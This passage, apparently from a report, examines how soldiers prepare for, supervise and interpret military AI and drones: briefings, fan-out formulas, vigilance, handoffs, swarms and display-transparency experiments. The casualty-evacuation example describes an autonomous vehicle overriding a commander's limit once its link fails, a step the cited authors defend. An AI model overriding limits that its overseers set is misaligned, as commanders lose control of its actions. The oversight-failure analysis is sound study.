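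Other secrecy mainly affects outsiders. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Maven has for years been exempt from Freedom of Information requests and that its budget is classified. The public also cannot read Part 2 of the British directive, *JSP 936*, which is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether crews get the documents they need.

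Documents also fall behind the software they describe. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway, a procedure designed for frequent updates. They found weak or missing guidance on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain and handling declining performance. They studied policy documents, so some programme offices may do better than the guidance. The U.S. Department of Defense does expect testing to keep pace with changes to a model, partly because training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

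Training courses can also lag behind the systems they cover. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for Maven trainers in February 2026, while an eight-hour operator course was still in development. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that the system was "being fielded so fast" that training had to come as quickly as possible. As an easy safeguard, crews can compare the version number on the model card with the one on the aircraft. If the numbers differ, they should treat the card's error rates as out of date.

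### A one-page briefing for a flight over snow

The drone in this briefing and its numbers are invented. It carries a camera and target-recognition software but no weapon. Its developers tested it in the desert, and its unit now has to fly it over snow.

| Item | What the crew hear | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Find military trucks on the forest road and report their positions. | Commander's order |
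| **Limits** | Stay between the bridge and the sawmill, 10:00 to 11:30. Report trucks only. | Commander's order |
| **Expected conditions** | Bright sun, 20 cm of fresh snow, −8°C. | Weather report |
| **Tested conditions** | Desert, dry ground, daylight. The software found 90% of trucks. | Test summary, version 4.1 |
| **Known errors** | It labels one bus in eight as a truck. It often misses trucks under netting. | Model card, version 4.1 |
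| **Lost link** | After 20 seconds the drone climbs and flies back to its launch point. The screen freezes on the last picture. | Operator manual |
| **Software** | Version 4.2 since Tuesday, with fewer false alarms from dust. Developers did not repeat the full test. | Change notice |
| **Stop** | "Return" brings the drone home. "Labels off" removes the boxes and keeps the video. | Operator manual |
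| **Authority** | Anyone in the crew may order a return. Only the company commander may extend the area. An analyst must confirm each truck before anyone reports it as a target. | Commander's order |

The "tested conditions" line should change the plan, because comparing it with the weather report shows that the 90% figure comes from a different landscape. The known errors do too, since the bus figure describes buses on sand. Operators could not rely on high confidence scores either, because the developers also checked those in the desert.

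Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms, which had become good enough in the desert, fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow. The team collected new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the models. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10% and 30%, began to recover, but this took time.

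Civilian researchers have also found snow difficult. Mokayed and Sozos (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, filmed vehicles from drones in the Nordic region because a lack of data was holding back detection in heavy snow. Their footage ranges from snowfall under cloud to fresh snow in bright sunshine, so even the statement "tested in snow" would need to specify the kind of snow. *Enhancing Vehicle Detection under Adverse Weather Conditions with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that studies using this footage show detectors still struggle when weather and terrain change.

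The main danger on this flight is that the crew will take an empty screen to mean the road is clear. Suppose four trucks are on the road and the software finds each one with a probability of 90%. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and a crew that sees nothing could reasonably report the road clear. If the probability of finding each truck falls to 30%, the chance of missing all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Snow that hides one truck probably hides the others, so the true chance would be higher.

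The commander could have the crew fly with the labels off while analysts watch all the video. This takes more people, but the drone is still useful as a camera. The crew could also keep the labels as hints, provided nobody reports the road clear because there are no boxes on it. Telling the crew to be careful would achieve little unless they also search the video outside the boxes. If the drone were armed and chose its own targets, the commander should cancel the flight because of the same line.

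### What soldiers want to know

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, collected between December 2023 and September 2024. The researchers, who work for the US Army's Armaments Center, distributed four questionnaires, in person after field exercises and online, and received between 10 and 140 responses to each.

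At a minimum, the soldiers wanted to know how a system tells friend from foe, how accurately it does so, how often it has succeeded and failed in similar missions, what it can do, and its safe and effective ranges. Those who would decide whether to use it asked to try it themselves in many difficult conditions. They next most valued accounts from soldiers who had done so, and they also wanted test results from impartial third parties.

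Most of this should be in the manual or the test summary. None of the standard documents includes the record of similar missions, so units would have to build it from their own debriefs. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend creating databases that commanders and operators can easily use.

In written answers, some soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe. Some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire, which no recognition system can promise. A crew with those expectations needs to hear the real error rates before launch. The soldiers also wanted emergency stops and said they would have to stay close to such a system and watch it more carefully.

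The survey is more useful as a list of questions for a briefer to answer than as a measure of opinion. Some samples were tiny, and the researchers admit their questions did not distinguish clearly enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems. They also want future surveys to ask about specific weapons soldiers have used, so that the answers are less theoretical.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal can provide some of the direct experience that soldiers ask for. The simplest form is the back brief, in which subordinates explain the plan to their commander in their own words so that the commander can catch misunderstandings. Crews can do something similar with a machine by having it display the area, times and target types it will use. This catches typing errors, such as a corridor entered with two digits swapped.

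Crews can also cut the link over safe ground and watch what the drone does, which is more convincing than reading about it in a manual. Instructors should include wrong labels in the exercise so that it doesn't become a rote drill like those in Patriot training.

For the snow flight, the unit could park 20 of its own trucks on a snowy road and fly over them. If the detection rate has fallen to 30%, the software will find about six, and the crew will see the problem within minutes. But a good result can't replace a proper test. If the software finds 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 68% and 99%, and the enemy's trucks may look different from the unit's own.

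### Meaningful human command

This preparation matters more when nobody can intervene later. Debate about autonomous weapons has largely centred on "meaningful human control", usually understood as an operator overseeing a system with enough information and time to step in. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong aim for armed forces, because an enemy can jam the link it depends on and constant oversight gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. They would extend to machines the practice of mission command, in which commanders state the purpose and limits of a task and leave the method to subordinates. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" modelled on the instructions patients leave for their future medical care.

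A fictional casualty evacuation illustrates the idea. A wounded soldier needs surgery, aircraft can't reach the area, and the commander sends the soldier to hospital on a self-driving ground vehicle. The commander chooses one of three proposed routes, which has partial cover, and orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal, and it must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5% to the travel time. It repeats the mission, route and main constraints back. On the way it slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% to the travel time and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour once the notification gets through.

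The main objection is that the machine overrode the limit as soon as it lost the link, which is exactly when the commander was relying on that limit. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a good human subordinate would have done the same, that the detour served the commander's purpose, and that the commander remains accountable. This reply is persuasive for a detour with a dying soldier aboard, but much less so for a weapon, which under US policy should stop or ask for input instead. A machine that overrides a limit to serve the commander's purpose also has to interpret that purpose correctly, and the chapter concedes that nobody has yet defined or measured machine understanding.

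Part of the trouble is that the order, as worded, only requires the vehicle to notify the commander about a delay above 5%, but Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as needing approval. A briefing could remove the ambiguity by marking each limit as firm or flexible and specifying which ones still apply without a communications link. The proposal may also be closer to existing policy than its name suggests. The UK Ministry of Defence still bases its policy on meaningful human control, but says that people exercise it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which need not mean constant supervision.

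### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, puts more weight on what operators learn by working with a system. He compares opaque AI to a military dog. A handler can't see into the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash. Wood wants AI operators to build the same familiarity by being there while developers train the system, so they can see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field they could halt a strike they judged too dangerous. Afterwards they would help with repairs and have a say in retraining.

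In the snow example, a handler who had seen the model trained only on sand would probably have raised the alarm without reading the model card. Wood thinks good handlers know that, however familiar they are with a system, they can't be sure how it will behave in a new environment.

Software, however, can change in ways that a dog does not. An update can replace the behaviour a handler has learned to expect, and a single error can appear at once in many platforms if they share one model. People also misread machines. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. The soldiers might take this for affection and treat the vehicle like the platoon's dog. Wood accepts that networked errors and emotional attachment make working with machines different from working with animals. He cites a bomb-disposal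 soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

He proposes keeping handlers involved whenever developers retrain or repair the system, so that their knowledge of it stays current. To limit attachment, he would pair each handler with an AI program and load the program into a vehicle shortly before a mission, so that the vehicle stays expendable. These measures would solve much of the problem for a small specialist unit. But he offers no experimental evidence that handlers' instincts about AI are reliable, and he says only empirical research can settle whether explanations from the system would improve or weaken those instincts. The approach also takes far more time than an eight-hour course, and it is hard to see how one person could get to know 20 drones this way.

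## How many systems can one person supervise, and for how long?

Armed forces often use several people to run one drone, and it would be more efficient for one person to run several, as The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* points out. How many drones one person can run depends on what that person has to do, how often each drone needs help, and how long the person can stay alert.

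### Approving, vetoing and watching

People and machines share control in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Demand on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | Accepts or rejects each proposed action | The action does not happen | One decision per action, so the work grows with the number of drones |
| **Veto** | Gets notice of each action and can cancel it within a time limit | The action goes ahead | Spotting and judging every notice before time runs out |
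| **Watch** | Follows the overall picture and steps in if something looks wrong | The system carries on | Long quiet periods, then a sudden need to understand what is going on |

Approval and veto arrangements differ most when the operator is distracted. If the operator has to approve each attack, a brief distraction may lose a target, but under a veto it lets the attack go ahead. If an operator has 30 seconds to cancel an attack and four drones signal attacks at the same moment, that leaves 7.5 seconds for each, provided the operator notices immediately.

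The Pentagon envisions more supervision "on the loop" in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026. In this role, a person watches the software instead of approving each action. Chan (2017) explains in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* that this person has to evaluate the software's decisions, diagnose problems and recognise when to overrule it. This takes about as much understanding as approving each action, and the operator gets less practice.

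*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a similar choice for operators of autonomous ships. Some supervisors assess incoming information and decide whether to take over. Others stand by until the ship alerts them, which is safe only if the ship can detect when it needs help. A system that is confident in a wrong answer, such as a drone that mislabels a bus as a truck, may not send an alert.

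### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can effectively run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, work it out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because much of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.)

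Suppose a drone can search a road for 120 seconds before it needs help, and the operator then spends 20 seconds giving it a new route. Each drone goes through a cycle of 140 seconds and takes up 20 of them, or one-seventh of the operator's time. Seven drones would therefore fill the operator's time completely. In general:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

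With these numbers, 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. The "plus one" is the drone the operator is helping while the other six run on their own.

This assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from the same formula and add waiting time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

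Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds on average, fan-out falls to 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

The adjusted formula is more a cautious rule than an exact account of the operator's time. While one drone waits, the operator is busy with another, so the formula counts some of that time twice. But time lost because the operator hasn't noticed a problem really is lost. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not a prediction.

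They also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In the example, four drones would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five would take that to 71%. So even with no waiting, a sensible planner would stop at four or five drones rather than seven.

Both formulas use averages and assume identical vehicles that work independently, but drones on the same mission often run into trouble together, for instance when they all fly into the same jamming. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the person has more to remember. A longer neglect time is not always an improvement, since an engineer could achieve it by making the robot slower.

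### Experiments with four and eight drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their ideas on 12 people, nine of whom were officer cadets or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences in two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest showed a table of times, and the next showed a graphical timeline. A third added advice on how to avoid busy periods. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

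Waits averaged 82 seconds while the operator worked out a solution, 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Typical lapses included forgetting to fire, which left a drone circling, and letting a drone fly into a threat area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% even with the veto version of the software, which did most of the work, and by up to 67% with other versions.

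The version that gave advice did badly when plans changed often. Its users fixated on smoothing out the busy periods the software predicted and lost track of what the drones were doing. Only three people used each version, so this could partly reflect who happened to get which one. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the times measured in it don't carry over directly to a real mission.

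Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, asked 28 people to search for tornado survivors with simulated drones and then deliver supplies. Only five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Every participant flew 12-minute missions with four drones and with eight. They found 91% of the 20 survivors with four drones and 83% with eight. The share of survivors who received supplies did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

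With eight drones, people gave about a quarter more instructions in total (roughly 43 compared with 34), but each drone received fewer, about five instead of nine. On average, people used only seven of the eight drones to deliver supplies. This is consistent with attention being the limit.

However, the search area also grew, from 1.85 to 3.60 square miles, while the number of survivors stayed at 20. Hartzler and colleagues think this is the most likely reason people found fewer survivors. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the number of drones per square mile barely changed, so well-directed drones should have covered the larger area nearly as thoroughly. But the design can't separate the effect of adding drones from the effect of enlarging the area, and the researchers plan to hold the area constant or add survivors in future.

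Chan cites an older estimate, consistent with these results, that one person can manage around four or five heavily automated vehicles. But an estimate from simulations with clear tasks is better used as a starting point for a unit's own rehearsals than as a staffing rule.

### Staying alert

Too little work causes a different problem, because people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. In 1943 the British asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why aircrew were missing German submarines on their radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He had people watch a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their accuracy dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes (*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*). Psychologists have repeated this finding, called the vigilance decrement, many times,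 but its cause remains unsettled after more than 75 years, according to *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026).

Drone supervisors have more to do than Mackworth's watchers, but sometimes only slightly more. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports a four-hour simulation in which the drones needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time, and they generally became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* describes them checking their phones, reading and getting up for snacks. The simulation required their input only 5% of the time, but they spent 11% of the time interacting with it, apparently because they wanted something to do.

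The best performer paid the most attention. But the runner-up scored only 1% less despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. The runner-up looked back at the screen often enough to help when needed. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. A related MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, found that attention fell over the mission but performance did not necessarily fall.

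These results are reassuring about average performance when a colour code shows people which targets are hostile. They are less so for a crew watching a house for days in case one person walks out, because looking away for 30 seconds could ruin the mission. Real shifts can also last 12 hours, three times as long as the experiment. Neither study establishes a safe shift length, and Mastracchio and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how often people should switch attention and for how long. Until then, a crew could rotate the person at the screen and have a second person check in at irregular intervals.

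### Taking back control

A supervisor whose attention has drifted may have to take over suddenly. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested how pilots are affected by the way software takes over jobs and hands them back (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). In the study, 24 qualified Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, did four jobs at once on a desktop computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. The software could take over one of the jobs when a model estimated that the pilot was overloaded, and give it back when the workload was low. In "voluntary" sessions the software suggested the change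 and the pilot decided, while in "forced" sessions it made the change and the pilot could not reverse it. A panel explained the software's decisions in half of the sessions of each kind.

The researchers froze the simulation from time to time and asked the pilots what was going on. On questions about understanding the situation, pilots averaged 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 with voluntary handoffs and 0.57 to 0.70 with forced ones. With voluntary handoffs, they also spent about half as long watching the fuel task while the software handled it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-founded trust. Voluntary handoffs did not clearly reduce workload.

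Part of the advantage in understanding comes from the test itself. One sample question asked which jobs the software had taken over in the previous round, and pilots who had made those choices themselves would remember them better. Knowing what the machine is in charge of is still useful, and the Patriot tactical director lacked that knowledge in 2003. But pilots scored slightly lower with voluntary handoffs on noticing immediate facts, such as the state of the warning lights.

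Vogl and colleagues recommend making handoffs voluntary by default and forcing them only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision. This seems sensible, but they tested 24 people in ten-minute sessions at a desk, and nobody was controlling a drone. We can also learn little from the study about an operator who must take over a drone that has just failed, when there may be no time to offer a choice.

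Control can also pass between people. In a Marine Corps test in May 2026, troops on the ground launched a small attack drone, then handed it to operators in a helicopter orbiting miles away (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*). The new operators receive the video, but unless someone tells them, they won't know which labels their colleagues have learned to distrust or why the drone is ignoring a particular truck.

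### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

The US Army took weaponised robotic combat vehicles to a live-fire range at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) followed four crews, eight soldiers in all, who controlled the robots from inside a modified armoured vehicle. Two people ran each robot, one operating the vehicle and the other its gun.

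The crews fought seven engagements worth up to 100 points each and needed 70 points to qualify in each one. Two crews qualified in all seven, with total scores of 685 and 684. Another scored zero in its first engagement and 100 in each of the rest. The least experienced crew qualified in only three and finished with a total of 299, because its members were slow to identify and engage targets.

The soldiers operating the vehicles gave them a low average rating for trustworthiness, 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did many tasks by hand despite substantial training, and the displays had technical problems. The autonomous driving mode also had a limited speed, partly for safety. The good scores were therefore evidence that the crews could shoot well with the equipment, but not that they could supervise an autonomous vehicle.

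To find out what set the better crews apart, the researchers transcribed four gunnery runs and used software to count types of words. Higher-performing crews spoke more formally and used more perception words, such as "look", "heard" and "saw". These usually made up 6–8% of their speech, compared with about 4% in the lowest-scoring run and 2.7% in ordinary language. A crew member who keeps saying what they see gives the others a chance to catch mistakes, so the habit could well help. But crews that find targets quickly may talk this way because they have more to report, and four runs are too few to tell.

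The gunners also gave the self-driving system poor ratings, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the operators beside them. If so, asking each crew member whether a system can be trusted may collect the same opinion several times.

### Directing uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct its collaborative combat aircraft in flight. In October 2026 it announced that an F-22 pilot had given broad instructions to one of these aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A, whose software turned the instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready aircraft of this type by 2032.

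In this demonstration, the F-22 pilot directed only one YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or combat tasks the drone performed. The Air Force also published nothing about the pilot's workload or how often the pilot had to step in, so the test can't show how many such aircraft one pilot could handle. New Atlas's *Skunk Works makes history* describes the Air Force's plan to pair 1,000 of them with 500 crewed fighters, which implies two per pilot.

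Earlier tests showed why interaction time matters. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone with a tablet in the cockpit. A vice president of General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, has said that managing a tablet while flying a fighter and operating its weapons is really hard. By a February 2026 test, the company had replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

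A pilot starts with much less spare attention than someone at a desk. Suppose that flying and fighting in the F-22 takes half the pilot's time, and each wingman takes another seventh, like the drones above. One wingman would bring the total to 64%, and two would bring it to 79%, past the 70% mark where performance suffers. For a pilot to manage two, designers would have to shorten the pilot's instructions or build aircraft that need them less often.

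### Swarms

In a swarm, the drones coordinate with one another, and the operator instructs the group instead of steering each drone. This changes the fan-out calculation because one order may cover 20 drones.

Small swarms are already in combat use in Ukraine. The Straits Times describes a system called Pasika, whose drones fly themselves to an area and circle until an operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. A separate company, Swarmer, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one operator controlling a scout drone and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

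Larger numbers come from exercises and demonstrations. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) reports that soldiers at Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania with nearly 1,000 personnel, sometimes massed tens of drones at a time, but it does not give the number of operators. Sweden presented a swarm in January 2025 with a video of ten quadcopters sending back footage, according to Gosselin-Malo's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025). China's state broadcaster has shown a system called Atlas whose command vehicle can supposedly manage 96 drones, and compared it to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts.

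A swarm reduces the operator's work in flying the drones but not in judging targets. If 25 drones each propose a different target and the operator takes 20 seconds over each, the last drone waits more than eight minutes for an answer. The operator could instead tell the swarm to attack any tank in the area, which takes one decision but makes the swarm an autonomous weapon system. So a claim that one person "controls" 96 drones means little unless we know how many decisions that person makes.

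Drones that coordinate can also spread mistakes. Russia's V2U attack drones attack in an order set by their wing colours, and each watches the ones ahead. If one loses sight of the drone in front, it may move ahead out of turn and cause those behind it to do the same, according to The Straits Times. An operator watching 20 separate video feeds could easily miss the cause.

### When the link fails or the fight lasts seconds

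Olsen and Goodrich treat a communications delay as similar to neglect, because the robot has to operate without help in both cases. A drone that performs acceptably for only two minutes without attention will therefore perform unacceptably for the last three minutes of a five-minute jam, and the operator won't be able to intervene.

A drone that needs approval for each attack can't attack while its link is jammed, which is safe but may make it useless. A drone that attacks unless vetoed is more dangerous, because it receives no signal whether the operator agrees or jamming blocks the veto. Designers can avoid this by making the drone cancel an attack if it loses the link during the veto period. People who are only watching an autonomous weapon can no longer stop it when the link is jammed, so they depend on the limits set before launch. The Air Force still has to test how its uncrewed wingmen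 behave under jamming and interrupted communications, according to *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* (Tom's Hardware).

Trouble can continue after the link returns. If seven drones reconnect at once and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, the last will wait two minutes. The operator also has to find out what each one did in the meantime. Crews could agree in advance which drones to check first, starting with any that are armed.

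Some engagements are too short for a person to supervise, even with a perfect communications link. Suppose a ship detects a missile 6 kilometres away, travelling towards it at 300 metres per second. The missile will hit in 20 seconds. If the sailor needs 5 seconds to notice the warning, 10 to judge it and 3 to act, only 2 seconds remain for the gun to destroy the missile. If two missiles arrive together, the sailor does not have time to judge both.

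Phalanx operators choose the gun's mode instead of reviewing individual shots. While automatic fire is on, someone also has to watch for friendly aircraft approaching the area. Planners should assign a person to that job and give them the authority to turn off automatic fire without asking permission.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that people who supervise drone swarms may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt, and that whoever was nearest the system tends to be blamed. Longo is writing mostly about disaster response, but the Patriot director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 was in much the same position.

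## What should the display explain, and does it help?

An operator with only a few seconds for each drone has to judge the software's proposals from what is on the screen. Showing the reasons for a proposal might help the operator spot a bad one, but it also gives them more to read and could make a bad proposal more convincing. Researchers have tested these effects mostly with simulated vehicles, using software they deliberately made wrong some of the time.

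### Three levels of explanation

Many of the military experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. An "agent" here is software that observes its surroundings and acts towards a goal. The model sorts what a display could show into three levels, which correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its state, goal and plan. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the conditions that limit its choices. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and what is uncertain.

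Suppose a drone is watching a road, and its software proposes following a truck that has just left a convoy.

| Level | What the display might show | What the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| **1. State and goal** | "Following truck 3 north to the sawmill. Battery 60%." | The commander wanted the convoy watched, not a single truck. |
| **2. Reasoning** | "Chose truck 3 because its shape matches a rocket launcher." | Truck 3 is a crane, which the crew saw yesterday. |
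| **3. Projection and uncertainty** | "Arrival in 6 minutes with 45% battery. Link likely to drop for 40 seconds behind the ridge. Netting hides the rear of the truck." | Someone needs to decide now what the drone should do without a link. |

The model is a checklist of what to display, and a designer still has to turn it into a screen that people can read quickly. It also doesn't ensure that the operator can check any of the explanation. The second row of the table, for example, helps only because the crew saw the crane yesterday.

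### When reasons help

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions, and the display gave a different amount of explanation in each block. In three missions per block, the first choice was wrong because the software lacked outside information such as the commander's intent or recent intelligence. The more the display explained, the better people performed and the more they trusted the software. The added explanation didn't make them take longer or report a higher workload.

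The type of error probably contributed to this good result. An operator who has read the commander's latest message can easily see that it is missing from a list of the software's reasons. The list would help much less with an error that the operator had no independent way of detecting.

The Army's RoboLeader experiments show how much this matters. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two of them, each with 60 people recruited through a university and aged about 21 on average. Each participant supervised a convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. The RoboLeader software proposed six route changes per mission, two of which were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones by using messages from a commander, such as a report that a hazard on the original route had cleared. Meanwhile, they searched camera feeds for threats and answered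 questions about the situation.

Some participants saw only RoboLeader's recommendation, others also saw the reason for it, and a third group also saw how long ago RoboLeader had received the information behind it, such as one, four or six hours. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader gave longer reasons that listed each hazard and how it had weighed them. The table gives the average for each group of 20 people over three missions.

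| Experiment | Display | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: hazards on one route** | Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| | With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| **2: hazards on both routes** | Recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
| | With reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
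| | With reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, people who saw no reasons accepted about half of the wrong proposals. Showing the reason cut this by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues think people deferred to the software because they couldn't tell what the age implied. That is plausible, but they didn't measure ambiguity directly. The age of a report clearly matters to a convoy, so hiding it seems like the wrong fix. It might work better to state the consequence ("report is six hours old, patrol may have moved") and teach crews how to use the information.

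The group that accepted the fewest wrong proposals also trusted RoboLeader least, with an average rating of 54 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 59 and 62 for the other two groups. Only its gap with the highest group was statistically clear. An armed force that chose the display its operators trusted most could easily have picked one that led them to accept more wrong proposals.

Giving reasons made no reliable difference in the second experiment. Knowing the hazards on both routes had already reduced wrong acceptances to about one in six. But people also rejected around three or four of the twelve correct proposals, so they made slightly fewer correct decisions overall than in the first experiment. A dissertation on the same experiments, Wright (2016), *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, reports that the extra information led to more rejections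 whatever the display showed, so it seems to have made people more willing to reject both good and bad proposals.

### When people ignore the extra detail

In theory, Level 3 helps because an operator who can see trouble coming has time to act. Boyce, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015) with 45 students who monitored a simulated ground robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. The first group of 15 saw icons for the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications, which turned from green to yellow to red as each got worse. The second group also saw coloured zones on the map for shelling, jamming and difficult terrain, which explained why an icon had changed. The third group saw all this plus the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route, and the opacity of the zones showed how certain the information was.

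The three groups scored about the same, at 78%, 78% and 76%, on the questions that every group had the information to answer. Only the second group trusted the robot more after the experiment than before it. When Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display had been useful, 12 of the 15 people in the third group named the basic status icons. Nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings.

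This is weak evidence against Level 3. The students couldn't steer the robot or overrule it, so the study has no error rate for the robot and doesn't show whether predictions improve decisions. Hardly any of the eight questions were about the future, so students had little reason to look at the predictions. Boyce and colleagues also say their groups were too small and that the study is best treated as a pilot. Still, it suggests that people may ignore information they have no immediate use for.

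The explanatory panel in the Army handoff experiment showed the pilots their estimated workload, the thresholds at which the software took over a job or gave it back, and some settings they could change. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload. They recommend hiding it by default and letting pilots open it when needed.

The averages Vogl and colleagues report don't clearly support this. Pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. They write that pilots were better at predicting what would happen next without it, but their table of averages shows the opposite, with scores of about 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without. Pilots did understand the current situation slightly better without it. An extra panel could well distract someone doing four jobs at once, but this experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

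### Explanations can make people agree more

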